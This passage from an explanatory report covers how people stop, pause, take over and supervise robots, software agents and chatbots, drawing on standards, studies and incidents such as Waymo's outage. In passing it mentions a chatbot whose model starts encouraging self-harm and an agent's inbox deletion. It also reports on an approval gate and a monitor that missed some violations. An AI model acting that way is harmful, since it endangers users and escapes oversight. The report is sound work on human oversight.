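However, the robot has to finish sitting before anyone is close enough for it to fall on them. Suppose it takes two seconds to detect a person and sit down (an invented figure; a buyer should ask Agility for the real one). A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m in that time. The robot is 1.81 m tall and might fall while sitting down, so it has to detect them from at least 4.8 m away, which it can't do around a blind corner.

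Agility defines "cooperative safety" as sharing a space with people at a safe distance without touching them, which is narrower than the term may suggest. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that legged humanoids remain less predictable near people than similar wheeled robots and pose a bigger safety risk.

### Standards for robots that have to balance

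No published ISO safety standard deals specifically with industrial robots that have to balance. According to BSI's notice of the proposed standard, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes them, and the standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around. An ISO working group is now writing ISO 25785-1, which covers robots with "actively controlled stability". These robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

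By mid-2026, national members were reviewing the text as a committee draft. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, so publication before mid-2028 seems unlikely. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European version, begun in January 2026.

The draft wouldn't have applied to the dancing robot in Cupertino. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. For other settings, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. But Prather and Keller note that ISO 13482 requires only that designs minimise instability, and refers to stability tests for wheelchairs. The rules are therefore less specific for humanoids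 that meet untrained people than for humanoids in warehouses, when they should be more specific.

The usual performance levels don't fit balancing very well either. They count dangerous failures per hour, but a humanoid can fall without any part failing, because somebody bumped into it or the floor was wet. Prather and Keller suggest measuring how often the robot succeeds at the behaviour itself. In one of their proposed tests, someone knocks the robot off balance and records how often and how quickly it recovers, how hard it hits the ground, and whether its final pose is safe. They acknowledge that good test results may not carry over fully to real work.

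For Digit-style robots, they also sketch, as an illustration only, a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended depending on its speed. When a person enters the zone, the robot keeps both feet on the ground, stays almost motionless and holds a pose from which it would fall away from the person. A fixed radius may be too small if the robot has its arms up, since Digit 5 can work at a height of 2.2 m.

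### Releasing the brakes by hand

People often need to move a robot after stopping it, for example to clear a doorway or get its wheel off someone's foot. Restarting it to do this is a bad idea because the fault may still be there. A manual brake release lets them move a joint or wheel without the motors.

The release on a spring-applied brake can be a mechanical lever that pulls the spring away or a button that powers the brake from a separate battery. The lever is better for freeing a trapped person because it works even when the robot has no power at all. With either release, the brake should clamp again as soon as the operator lets go.

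The main danger is that gravity will move the robot when its brakes are released. If someone releases the shoulder brake of a raised arm, the arm drops, perhaps onto the person they are trying to free. Holding up a 10 kg arm by the wrist takes about 5 kg of force if its centre of mass is halfway along, and 10 kg if the hand also holds a 5 kg load. One person should therefore support the arm before another releases the brake, and each joint should have its own release. If a wheeled robot is on a ramp, anyone on the downhill side of the controls should stay out of its path.

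A fallen humanoid may be harder to deal with than a stuck arm. Two people may struggle to lift a 129 kg robot off somebody, especially if its joints are limp and its body sags in the middle. Rescuers need to know where to grip, whether the joints will hold, and whether rolling the robot is safer than lifting it. Those instructions should be on the robot, because rescuers won't look for the manual while a colleague is trapped.

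### The robot that remembers where it was going

An emergency stop cuts power to the motors but usually leaves the robot's plans in its memory. The University of Hertfordshire's Care-O-bot may therefore set off for its old destination after a reset.

Robot House describes a reset that takes several steps. The user makes sure the wireless stop is connected and pressed, releases the buttons on the robot, and takes the red cap off the wireless device. They then hold a green button until a light blinks, turn a key on the robot for a few seconds, and let go of the green button. Finally, they recover the robot modules they intend to use.

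Nobody is likely to do all this by accident. However, the user never has to confirm that they still want the robot to make its old journey, and they are right next to it when they turn the key. If its control software is running, the robot announces "emergency button released", but a bystander wouldn't know from this that it may be about to drive off.

A goal that was sensible when the robot received it may no longer be sensible when the robot is reset. For example, a waiter might stop a serving robot on its way to table 12 and push it against the wall. If a colleague resets it a quarter of an hour later, it could set off through a queue of customers towards people who have already eaten. It may also have lost track of its position when the waiter pushed it.

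Clearing the goal whenever someone presses the emergency stop would prevent this, but someone would then have to enter the goal again. A less drastic solution is to keep the goal and show it next to the separate start button. The robot should then check its position, signal that it is about to move, and start slowly. Digit 5 already gives visual and audible cues before it moves, according to Claims Journal, though its maker presents these as a general safety feature, not a restart procedure.

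Robot arms can lunge on restart for a similar reason. If the software keeps advancing an arm's target position while the motors are off, the arm may jump to catch up when power returns. Designers can prevent this by resetting the target to the arm's actual position before the motors restart.

### Half-finished payments and deletions

A software agent can be stopped partway through an action. Suppose a user stops an agent after it has sent a payment but before the shop has replied. The shop may or may not have taken the money, and the agent has no record of which, so trying again could charge the user twice.

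A well-designed payment service lets the agent attach a unique number to each purchase, and doesn't charge twice for the same number. After a stop, the agent's software should use that number to check whether the payment went through. Until it finds out, it should tell the user that the payment is uncertain.

| Stopped during | Possible result | Sensible end state |
|---|---|---|
| A payment | Nobody knows whether the money moved | Look up the payment and don't retry it |
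| A bulk deletion | Some items gone, others still there | List the deleted items and keep them recoverable |
| Moving a file | Two copies, one incomplete | Keep the original and remove the incomplete copy |
| A database update | Records that contradict each other | Cancel the whole update |
| A trip booking | A flight without a hotel | Show the cancellation deadline and let the user choose |

Databases have long avoided half-finished work by grouping related changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If someone stops a transfer between two accounts in the same database, the money can't leave one without reaching the other. But a trip booking involves several companies that don't share a database, so the software has to cancel each part separately, and an airline may charge for that.

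Finishing a small step is sometimes safer than abandoning it. Writing the last few kilobytes of a file takes a fraction of a second and avoids leaving the file corrupt. But the step has to be small, because the user may have pressed stop to prevent it. The system can finish deleting one email, for example, but not a batch of 5,000.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state that the user can restore. An agent that edits files can save one before every change, so the user can return the folder to how it was before any given change. This recovers only what the copy contains. Restoring a folder doesn't unsend an email the agent wrote about it, and it may erase corrections the user made after the stop. Before restoring anything, the software should save the current version and show the user what will change.

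Undo has the same limits, and its own steps can go wrong. Ordinary code should carry it out from a log of the agent's actions, since a model that misjudged the task may also misjudge the repair. The code should reverse the latest action first, because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If an agent created a folder and moved files into it, deleting the folder before moving the files back out would delete the files too.

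When an action can't be undone, the best substitute is to delay it. The software can hold outgoing email for a minute, or put deleted items in a trash folder that the agent has no permission to empty. Such a folder could let users recover their email after something like the OpenClaw inbox deletion. Delays get in the way of urgent work, so users will want to choose which actions they apply to.

### Jobs that come back

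Pending jobs are the software equivalent of Care-O-bot's old goal. When an agent is switched back on, some schedulers run every job they missed and others skip them, and neither default is safe for every job. If a user stops an agent on Monday, fixes the problem and restarts it the following Monday, running the missed jobs could send a customer seven daily reminders in a minute. Skipping them could mean that an important invoice due that week never goes out.

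After an emergency stop, the agent should restart with its queue on hold and show the user each queued job, its age, and what it would do. Jobs that only read information can resume with little confirmation. Jobs that spend money, delete things or contact people should need fresh approval, even if the user approved them before the stop. The price may have changed since then, or the user may have already paid the bill by hand.

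### When silence is the wrong ending

A chatbot that is talking to someone about suicide can do harm by stopping, even though it isn't moving anything or spending any money. If a safety filter or usage limit cuts off its reply and the screen goes blank, someone who has just described wanting to die may conclude that they said something unacceptable or that nobody wants to hear it.

If a chatbot's model has started encouraging self-harm, the software should stop its text immediately. The safe state is then a message that people wrote and checked beforehand, which a separate program displays without involving the model. It should tell the person that the chatbot has stopped, that this isn't their fault, and how to reach a human now. The contact details have to work where the person is. The crisis number 988, for example, works in the United States and Canada but not in Britain.

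The conversation should stay visible, since the person may want to show it to someone. It is harder to decide whether to leave the text box open, because closing it can make the person feel shut out, but an open box suggests that someone is reading. If it stays open, the page has to state plainly whether a human, a program or nobody will see what the person types. It must not state that help is on the way unless someone has confirmed it.

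Filters also produce false positives, and a novelist writing a sad scene may trigger one. The intervention is still worth including, but it should be gentle and let the user continue easily. If the user chooses to end the conversation instead, the software should let them. It can show the contact details once, but it should not make them argue to leave.

### What to tell the person who takes over

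A stop message should show the user what is finished, what is uncertain and what they can do about it. "Task cancelled" is a poor message because it leaves out what has already happened. An email agent might instead display: "Stopped at 6:03 pm. 212 emails are in the trash. 20 more may still be moving there. All scheduled runs are on hold." Buttons to restore the emails and review the schedule could follow. The software should fill in the numbers from its log and indicate when the log is incomplete.

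A robot's message has to be much shorter, because people may read it while somebody is hurt. "Stopped. Arm locked. Hold arm before pulling lever" would be enough on a display near the release. A light visible from a distance should also show whether the motors still have power, since a robot frozen under power looks the same as one with its brakes on.

A handover needs more detail, because the person receiving it has to continue the work or the conversation. For an agent's task, they need the user's original request, any limits the user set, the actions already completed, and anything with a deadline. For a robot, they need its location, what it is holding, and why it stopped. A model can write a summary, but the full record should come with it, since a summary can omit an important instruction.

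When a chatbot hands over a person in crisis to a human responder, the responder should first see the person's own words about their immediate danger, along with anything the chatbot has promised them. Making the person repeat the whole story is unkind and wastes time. The person should also know who is about to read the conversation, and the software should keep the contact details on screen until the responder replies.

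## What does a supervisor need besides a stop button?

Many problems a supervisor notices don't require a full stop. A serving robot may be about to squeeze through a crowd when there is a clear route behind it, or a chatbot may have quoted last month's price. If the only control is an emergency stop, the supervisor has to choose between a long interruption and letting the mistake happen. A better interface lets them pause the system, correct it or do part of the job themselves, and then return the work to the system. Whether they do so in time depends partly on how many other systems they are watching.

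### Between stopping and doing nothing

Herrmann presents intervention as a third option between shutting a system down and letting it carry on unchanged. A person changes what the system does for a limited time or in a single case, and the system then returns to normal. He uses the term "intervenability" for systems whose interface brings together everything a person needs to do this, from seeing what is going on to ending the change. One of his examples is an office coffee machine with a knob that makes one cup stronger but leaves the next person's coffee as usual. If the knob changed every later cup too, turning it would be a reconfiguration.

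The truck drivers who switch off their brake assistant near motorway entrances, and then forget to switch it back on, have no way to suspend it temporarily. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time and signals when it comes back on. The length of that time matters, since a truck at 80 km/h covers about 670 m in 30 seconds. If drivers press the button at every entrance, he thinks the system itself should be changed, perhaps so that it suspends the assistant at entrances automatically and warns the driver. Drivers would press the button less often, but they would lose the protection where cars cut in. Making the assistant better at judging merging cars seems safer.

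Herrmann blames people's reluctance to use the emergency stop on costly restarts. That reluctance is often reasonable under the formula that weighs needless stops against missed ones. Suppose a robot may be about to hit a rack of glasses, which would take an hour to clean up and replace. If an emergency stop loses five minutes, it is worth pressing only when the chance of a crash is above about 8%, whereas a pause that loses ten seconds is worth using above about 0.3%.

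A pause button that causes little disruption should get people to step in much earlier. It is the wrong control when someone may get hurt, because a paused robot still has power and can move again. The pause and emergency stop buttons should differ in colour, shape and position so that nobody presses the wrong one in an emergency.

### Six levels of intervention

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels according to how much planning they require.

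| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system until a set time or a change in the situation | Delaying a warehouse system's order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Takes detailed control, or changes one decision | Driving a self-driving car past a construction site |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, a limit or a rule | Lowering the car's speed through a scenic landscape |
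| 4 | Makes a temporary change to find out what it does | Raising a heating alarm's threshold to see whether that avoids a needless alarm |
| 5 | Sets a temporary change for a future period | Reducing garden watering for several days |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes, allowing for side effects | Delaying several energy-hungry appliances in a smart home until the sun is out |

He derived these levels from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan and respond to feedback, and did not test them experimentally. The boundaries between levels are not always clear. For example, he puts the short command "slow down" at level 2, although lowering the car's speed is his example of level 3.

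The levels also leave out time pressure. Steering a robot through a crowd takes little planning but all of a person's attention, whereas a supervisor can change next week's watering schedule without hurrying. People in a hurry can probably manage only a pause, a brief takeover or a simple correction such as a lower speed, so those controls belong on the main screen and the others can go in menus.

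### What the supervisor's screen should show

Herrmann found no empirical studies that derived design requirements for intervention interfaces, so he based his requirements on general rules for usable software and on reasoning. He knew of individual intervention functions, such as the party mode on a heating system, but no complete interface. Laboratory studies are difficult because the problems that call for intervention are rare and hard to reproduce. The specification below is therefore sensible design advice that still needs testing.

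| The supervisor needs | Serving robot | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | "Carrying soup to table 12" | "Archiving newsletters, 40 of 212" |
| Next action | The planned route on a map | The next batch of changes |
| A clear target for each control | The same large number on the robot and beside its buttons | The account and task beside each button |
| Pause | The robot waits, with its motors on | No new action starts |
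| Correct | Choose another route or a lower speed | Exclude a sender or folder |
| Take over | Steer the robot remotely | Finish the task by hand, with the agent locked out |
| Hand back | Check the robot's position and destination | Check the agent's revised plan |
| Confirmation | "Paused", once the wheels have stopped | "Paused", once the last action has finished |
| Log | Each command, who gave it, when and why | The same, plus the items affected |

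Seeing what a robot will do next is often more useful to a supervisor than seeing what it is doing now. If a robot moves at 1 m/s and the map shows the next 10 m of its route, the supervisor has up to ten seconds to intervene. A camera view may show the problem only when the robot has already reached it.

A supervisor watching five identical robots can easily pause number 4 by mistake when number 5 is heading for the stairs. Putting each robot's pause button on its camera feed would help, and so would a light on the robot that flashes when the supervisor selects it. A button that pauses all five should be separate and look different.

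A supervisor also needs confirmation from the machine itself that it has carried out the command. A button that changes colour when clicked shows only that the click registered. The screen should display "Pausing" until the robot's own sensors measure zero speed, and warn the supervisor if that takes more than a second or two, so they know to call someone near the robot.

Herrmann wants everyone affected to be able to tell when an intervention begins and ends, including people who didn't start it. A waiter should be able to see that someone is steering a robot remotely, because it may not follow its usual route. If residents override a smart-home alarm, their security company should be able to verify that it was them.

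A supervisor's interventions can end automatically. That suits a brake assistant, because the driver regains its protection when the intervention ends, but a paused robot should stay still until a person releases it, just as after an emergency stop. The system can still block a dangerous movement during a takeover, as long as it doesn't restart a movement that a person has halted.

A log can show an organisation when to change the system, as well as help it work out who was to blame. For the first purpose, Herrmann suggests that employees record why they intervened. If supervisors pause a robot at the same corner 20 times a week, the manager should probably change its route.

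### The Hector interface for rescue robots

An interface developed at the Technical University of Darmstadt for remotely operated rescue and inspection robots already has several of these features. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes versions for wheeled, tracked and walking robots. The Darmstadt team used the interface in competitions and at the site of a fire in a residential complex in Essen in 2022.

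The left side of the screen shows whether the robot is driving itself, under remote control, using its arm or in a safe mode. The whole interface changes colour with the mode, and the designers chose colours that colour-blind people can tell apart. During an autonomous mission, the operator sees the planned path and a list of tasks with the current one highlighted. Buttons let them pause, resume, stop the mission, skip a task or go back to the previous one.

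The camera pictures show their frame rate and delay, so the operator can tell how old they are. In a clear picture that is two seconds late, a robot moving at 1 m/s appears two metres behind its real position. When an action ends, a notice turns green for success, orange for cancellation or red for failure. Some switches, such as the one for the lights, can also read the robot's actual state, so the operator doesn't have to assume that the last command worked.

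The screen has an emergency stop, but Fabian and von Stryk restrict it to non-critical situations because its signal travels over an ordinary network and may not arrive. There are also separate hardware stops, which work without the interface and only send it their status. The operator can see on the screen which stop someone has pressed, which saves time when the robot won't move and nobody near it is answering the radio.

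Taking over also caused mistakes. Several times the operator thought the gamepad was controlling the arm when it was driving the robot, and the robot bumped into things. The team responded by giving arm control its own mode and colour scheme, but didn't report how much this helped.

The interface has a good record in competitions, including wins at an oil and gas inspection contest in 2017 and a plant disaster contest in 2018. These results don't show how much of the success was due to the interface rather than the robot or the operator. They also provide little evidence about supervising a fleet, since at a contest in a nuclear power plant the team gave each of its two robots its own operator and screen. The third option is still incomplete, because an operator has to halt the current autonomous program to make a change it doesn't support.

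### Taking over a chatbot conversation

Customer service software often lets an employee take over a conversation from a chatbot. The main technical requirement is that only one of them can reply or act at any moment. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot has told a customer that she can return a sofa after 90 days, when the limit is 30. A well-designed takeover would go like this:

1. The software puts the conversation on a list for staff, with the reason and how long the customer has been waiting. The trigger might be a request for a human, a refund above a set amount, or an employee who happens to notice the mistake.
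2. An employee opens the conversation and reads it. The chatbot is still replying at this stage, and the screen makes that clear.
3. She presses "Take over". The program that relays the messages blocks the chatbot from sending anything, discards any unfinished reply, and puts pending actions such as refunds on hold.
4. The screen confirms that the chatbot is off, lists the pending actions, and stops her colleagues from replying at the same time.
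5. The customer sees a notice that a person has joined, with the employee's name.
6. The employee corrects the mistake and decides whether the shop will honour the 90 days. She also approves or cancels each pending refund.
7. She closes the conversation or hands it back. Before a handback, she records what she agreed, and the software gives the chatbot that note together with the full conversation.
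8. The customer sees a notice that the chatbot is answering again and can ask for the employee to return.

The block in step 3 should work out-of-band, like a good software stop, so that the model can't contradict the employee. Letting the model draft replies for her can be useful, provided only she can send them.

A chatbot may send a reply in the second before the supervisor presses the stop button. The software should show her that message immediately, because otherwise she may apologise for one wrong promise without knowing about another. Silently editing the message afterwards would be worse, since the customer may have already read it.

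The employee might also take over and then get called away. The software should then alert a colleague and tell the customer that nobody is replying yet. It should not return the conversation to the chatbot after a few minutes, since she may have taken over because the chatbot was giving dangerous advice.

### Approving risky actions in advance

A supervisor can also control a system by approving certain actions before they happen. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) designed a software layer between an AI agent and the robot it controls. When the agent requests a skill, such as grasping an object, the layer allows, refuses or changes the request, or refers it to a person. For example, if people are nearby, it might permit a grasp but reduce its speed and force.

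In one experiment, a simulated agent requested medium- and high-risk actions in a space shared with people, with or without approval. The gate blocked every unapproved request. When the researchers removed it, every unapproved request went through. This is a useful check that the gate works and that nothing else in the system was blocking those requests. A rule to block unapproved actions should pass such a clean test, so the perfect score is not very surprising.

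The researchers simulated the human approvals by drawing them at random, so the result doesn't show whether a person would approve the right actions. A supervisor who clicks "Approve" on everything would get a perfect score, because the gate checks only that an approval exists. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave human decisions to a later study. Such a study should include some requests that people ought to refuse, and it should run at the pace of a real shift.

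A supervisor also needs to be able to pause an action after approving it, because approval can't cover what happens once the action starts. The same software monitored actions in progress, but it detected only 61% of the rule violations that the researchers introduced. It detected 25% of the violations in which people came too close to the robot, mainly because the researchers had configured it to ignore that signal outside spaces marked as shared with people.

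The software's checks before an action took less than a millionth of a second, but a person takes much longer to approve one. If each approval takes 20 seconds and each robot asks for one every five minutes, 15 robots would keep a supervisor busy the whole time. Requiring approval only for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo gives the supervisor more time to think about each one.

### How many systems one person can watch

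Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops too low, and the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working well again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

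If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11. One supervisor can handle at most 11 robots, because each one takes up 1 minute in every 11.

The "plus one" assumes that a robot keeps working while the person deals with it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, allow for robots that don't. If *O* is the share of interaction time during which the robot is also working, fan-out becomes *O* + neglect time / interaction time. A robot that stands still throughout the interaction has *O* = 0, so fan-out here is 10 instead of 11. The difference is proportionally larger for robots that need frequent help. With one minute of neglect and one minute of interaction, a person can handle two robots if they keep working during the interaction, but only one if they stand still.

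Olsen and Wood tested the idea with people who each had 18 simulated robots to search a maze for targets. They held races with cash prizes because some earlier participants had made little effort. With the simplest robots, people kept an average of 1.5 active. With robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, the average was 5.1, and it rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. In another test, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the average from 2.5 to 0.9.

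A restaurant should be suspicious of a supplier that promises "ten robots per supervisor" without describing the conditions. That ratio may work in an empty dining room at 4 pm and be far too high at 8 pm. Screen size also matters. When a lower-resolution display forced people to scroll, the estimated effort per interaction rose by 25% to 46%, which is a reason not to supervise a fleet from a phone.

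These experiments measured how many robots stayed active, not how many a person could keep safe, and the simulated robots never crashed. The first estimates of neglect time were also too high, because people often stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot. Even if a robot can work alone for 10 minutes, its supervisor may not leave it alone for that long.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a system spends waiting for help. It may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. They put this waiting time into the formula:

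fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits an average of one minute, the fan-out drops from 11 to 6. In a simulation of people supervising four military drones, including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and by 36% even when the drones were highly automated. Failing to notice that a drone needed attention caused more of the waiting than queues did. Cummings and Mitchell regard the corrected figure as an upper limit, and cite studies in which performance got much worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, a supervisor in the example should have at most seven robots.

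### When several systems need help at once

Fan-out is an average, so an emergency can occur while the supervisor is busy with another robot. If each of 11 robots needs attention 1/11 of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none needs it at a given moment is (10/11)^11, or 35%, and the chance that exactly one does is 39%. Two or more therefore need attention at once about 26% of the time.

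The outlook is worse for a robot that has just got into trouble, because the chance that at least one of the other ten already needs the supervisor is 1 − (10/11)^10, or 61%.

| Robots per supervisor | Average workload | Two or more need attention at once | Another robot already needs attention when one gets into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 1% | 9% |
| 4 | 36% | 4% | 25% |
| 7 | 64% | 13% | 44% |
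| 11 | 100% | 26% | 61% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because robots waiting in a queue need attention for longer than the calculation assumes. If another robot needs help while the supervisor is partway through a one-minute task, it waits about 30 seconds on average unless the supervisor interrupts the task. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 45 m in that time. The interface should therefore put urgent problems at the top of the screen and let the supervisor stop a robot without first closing their current task.

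Robots' requests for help are also not always independent, since one event can affect a whole fleet. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that a move is safe. This approval gate had worked in smaller outages, but that day the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion.

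Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. If every vehicle were on the road and each request took 30 seconds, which is a guess, the team could keep up only if each vehicle asked for help no more than about once every 21 minutes. If an outage made each vehicle ask every five minutes, Waymo would need about four times as many people. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions had disclosed how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly.

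Some of the taxis were also blocking one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff may have to free particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each one as a separate case. A supervisor needs a map of the whole jam and a way to move several vehicles in sequence. Cummings, now at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

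Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the taxis to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It is also giving the vehicles more information about outages so that they send fewer requests for help. Both are good responses, but the next event may not be a power cut, so adding staff would help too.

A restaurant with four robots could have the same problem on a smaller scale if its wireless network failed during dinner. All four might request help at once, and the supervisor might be unable to reach any of them. So each robot must be able to wait somewhere safe without a response, and the staff beside it need a stop button that works without the supervisor.

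## Do people use the control in time?

People who expect a robot to go wrong and have practised with its stop button can press it in about half a second or less. In ordinary use, people may take many seconds or never press it, often because they aren't sure whether they should stop the robot. This happened in a series of dance workshops even though someone's only job was to watch the robot with a hand over the button.

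### The button operators in the dance studio

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) reports on five three-day workshops, spread over more than a year, in which professional dancers improvised in close contact with robots. The team of four dancers and eight researchers settled on two robot arms, linked so that when one dancer moved the first arm by hand, the second made the same movement next to the other dancer. The software could also record a movement and replay it on either arm.

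Each robot arm had its own emergency stop button and operator, who watched the dancer and the robot closely. Other people ran the software, repositioned the arms between exercises and directed the dancing. The team had agreed beforehand when and how to use the buttons. It cut 60 clips from the recordings, analysed 13 closely and published transcripts of three.

In a clip from February 2024, a dancer was leaning back on cushions with their prostheses off while the team tested a movement before a dance. By mistake, the team replayed a recording from one robot arm on the other. The arms looked identical, but one had much more open space around it, so a movement that was harmless there could be dangerous on the other arm.

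| Time in the clip | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:12 | The button operator, whose hand is already over the button, shifts her gaze to follow the end of the arm as it moves lower |
| 0:20 | The dancer pulls both arms in and glances at her, and the software operator makes a concerned noise and stands up |
| 0:27 | The arm reaches its highest point and turns quickly towards the dancer's legs |
| 0:29 | The arm nears the dancer's left thigh, she presses the button, and the arm freezes with a loud clunk |

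The operator pressed the stop button two seconds after the arm turned towards the dancer, but nine seconds after other people had become visibly worried. Nobody voiced their unease in the ten seconds or so before she pressed it. She later recalled thinking, "My God, I haven't pressed it properly." She had also worried about shutting down the robot while the dancer was having a great time, although the dancer wasn't dancing at the time.

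In another clip from the same day, a dancer crouched under the arm while their partner controlled it with closed eyes. The partner swung the arm down and it touched the dancer's back. The button operator grimaced and tensed her shoulders, her hand hovering over the button, but did not press it. She believed the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. The dancer later called this one of the nicest moments they'd had with the robot, so holding off was probably right.

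The operators therefore couldn't use the arm's distance from the dancer to decide when to press the stop. Nobody pressed it in the clip where the arm touched the dancer, but somebody did in the clip where the arm only came near. They had to judge whether the dancer meant to take the risk, which depended on knowing the dancer's style and whether a dance was under way. The resting dancer pointed out that a person who is sitting and watching is not choosing to take risks the way a performer does.

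In the remaining transcript, the arm froze in a protective stop because a dancer had moved it faster than its preset limits allowed. This happened often, and the dancers found it frustrating because they couldn't feel the limit coming. Benford and colleagues suggest that an arm should resist gradually before it locks. That would also give a button operator some warning that a dance was nearing the robot's limits.

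We can't tell from the workshops how often operators hesitate or for how long, because there was only one emergency press. The researchers also took part in the sessions and picked the clips that interested them. But the conditions were close to ideal. The dedicated operator had been through safety briefings, knew the dancers and had a hand over the button. She could still hesitate, so a busier user, such as a waiter carrying four plates, can too.

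In one way, the dance operators had a harder problem than most restaurant staff, because their dancers wanted to touch the robot. A restaurant can use a simpler rule, such as stopping any robot that touches a customer unexpectedly. Even there, people may misread the robot's movements. The customers in Cupertino who laughed and filmed the dancing robot may have thought its flailing was part of the act.

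### Reaction times when people expect a fault

People react much faster in the laboratory. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987), nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth to a target and hit a palm button if it went too far, which happened in three of every 20 to 30 movements. At 45 cm/s, the men took about 0.25 seconds to react and the arm overran by 10.9 cm on average. At 15 cm/s, they took about 0.40 seconds and the overrun was 6 cm. Slowing the arm to a third of its speed cut the overrun by less than half, because the men took longer to notice that a slow arm had gone too far.

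These are best-case times, because the men had practised, knew that overruns were coming and had nothing else to do. Helander and colleagues also describe an earlier Japanese test that gave people more of a surprise. They pressed a button to raise a robot arm, and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop. Someone two standard deviations slower than average would take 1.42 seconds, and about 2% of people would be at least that slow if the times followed a bell curve.

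Designers should plan for those slow responses. A worker programming a robot arm may have their face 20 to 30 cm from it. American and international standards at the time limited the arm's speed to 25 cm/s. At that speed, it travels 13 cm during an average response and about 36 cm during a slow one, which is enough to hit the worker. The Japanese recommendation of 14 cm/s reduces the distance for a slow response to 20 cm.

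People are slower to stop a robot when they are distracted. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion*, tested five students and four industrial workers and found that a robot arm travelled further before they stopped it if they were also doing a more demanding task. It also travelled further in dim light and when its movement began at the edge of their vision. A waiter taking an order in a dimly lit restaurant, with the robot off to one side, faces all three conditions.

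People may also not notice the robot at all. According to *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987), this may be a bigger problem than slow reactions, because a robot technician has so much else to attend to. An average reaction time leaves out these failures if researchers calculate it only from the occasions when somebody responded.

The position and size of the button matter less, at least on a handheld control. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) tested ten positions and two sizes with 12 men. It timed only the hand movement, from leaving a touch pad to pressing the button. The average was 0.11 seconds for the best combination, a one-inch button on the front, and 0.17 seconds for the worst, a half-inch button on the side. The better button is worth choosing because it costs almost nothing extra, but a robot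 moving at 1.5 m/s travels only 9 cm in the 0.06 seconds saved, compared with 13.5 m during nine seconds of hesitation.

As a rough comparison, drivers get their foot to the brake pedal in about 0.7 seconds when they know exactly when they will have to brake, and in about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters their path. A person using a robot's emergency stop for the first time will probably be slower, because drivers have braked thousands of times, the pedal is always in the same place, and stopping is rarely embarrassing.

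Taking over from a self-driving car usually takes longer still, because the driver has to look up and work out what is going on. The driver then has to steer through traffic, which is harder than pressing a button, so takeover times shouldn't be used to estimate how long people take to press an emergency stop.

### Clenched hands and worried faces

The three-position enabling device exists because a startled person may either let go or clench their hand. The evidence engineers cite for this is thin. ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches* reproduces a note in the American robot standard that mentions tests showing both reactions. Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues, in *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, cite that note and research from a Japanese government safety institute, but don't say how many people let go and how many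 clenched. The device covers both reactions, so its designers don't need to know the proportions.

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of human grip strength in physical Human Robot Interaction*, measured clenching directly. Their operators held the handle of a motorised exoskeleton that guided them along a path and sometimes pulled them off it without warning. When this happened, the operators' grip tightened about 0.2 seconds before they began to push back. When they chose to change path themselves, they began to push about 0.3 seconds before their grip tightened. This suggests the clench is a reflex. However, Tran and colleagues show only sample recordings and don't state how many people they tested, and the result applies only to people already holding the machine.

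Some people freeze instead of letting go or clenching. An enabling device can't protect someone who freezes with the switch half squeezed, because that position lets the robot move.

Reflexes also don't help much when somebody else is in danger. *Emergency Stop Switch and Enabling Switch*, by Nobuhiro, Hidaka and colleagues at the switch maker IDEC, compares the two devices in several situations by reasoning, without an experiment. If workers don't see a danger to themselves until the last moment, an emergency stop will probably come too late, and the enabling switch protects them better. If they see a danger to another person, they have to stop the machine deliberately, so the emergency stop is usually more useful. The dance operators were in that position, and so is a waiter who sees a robot heading for a customer.

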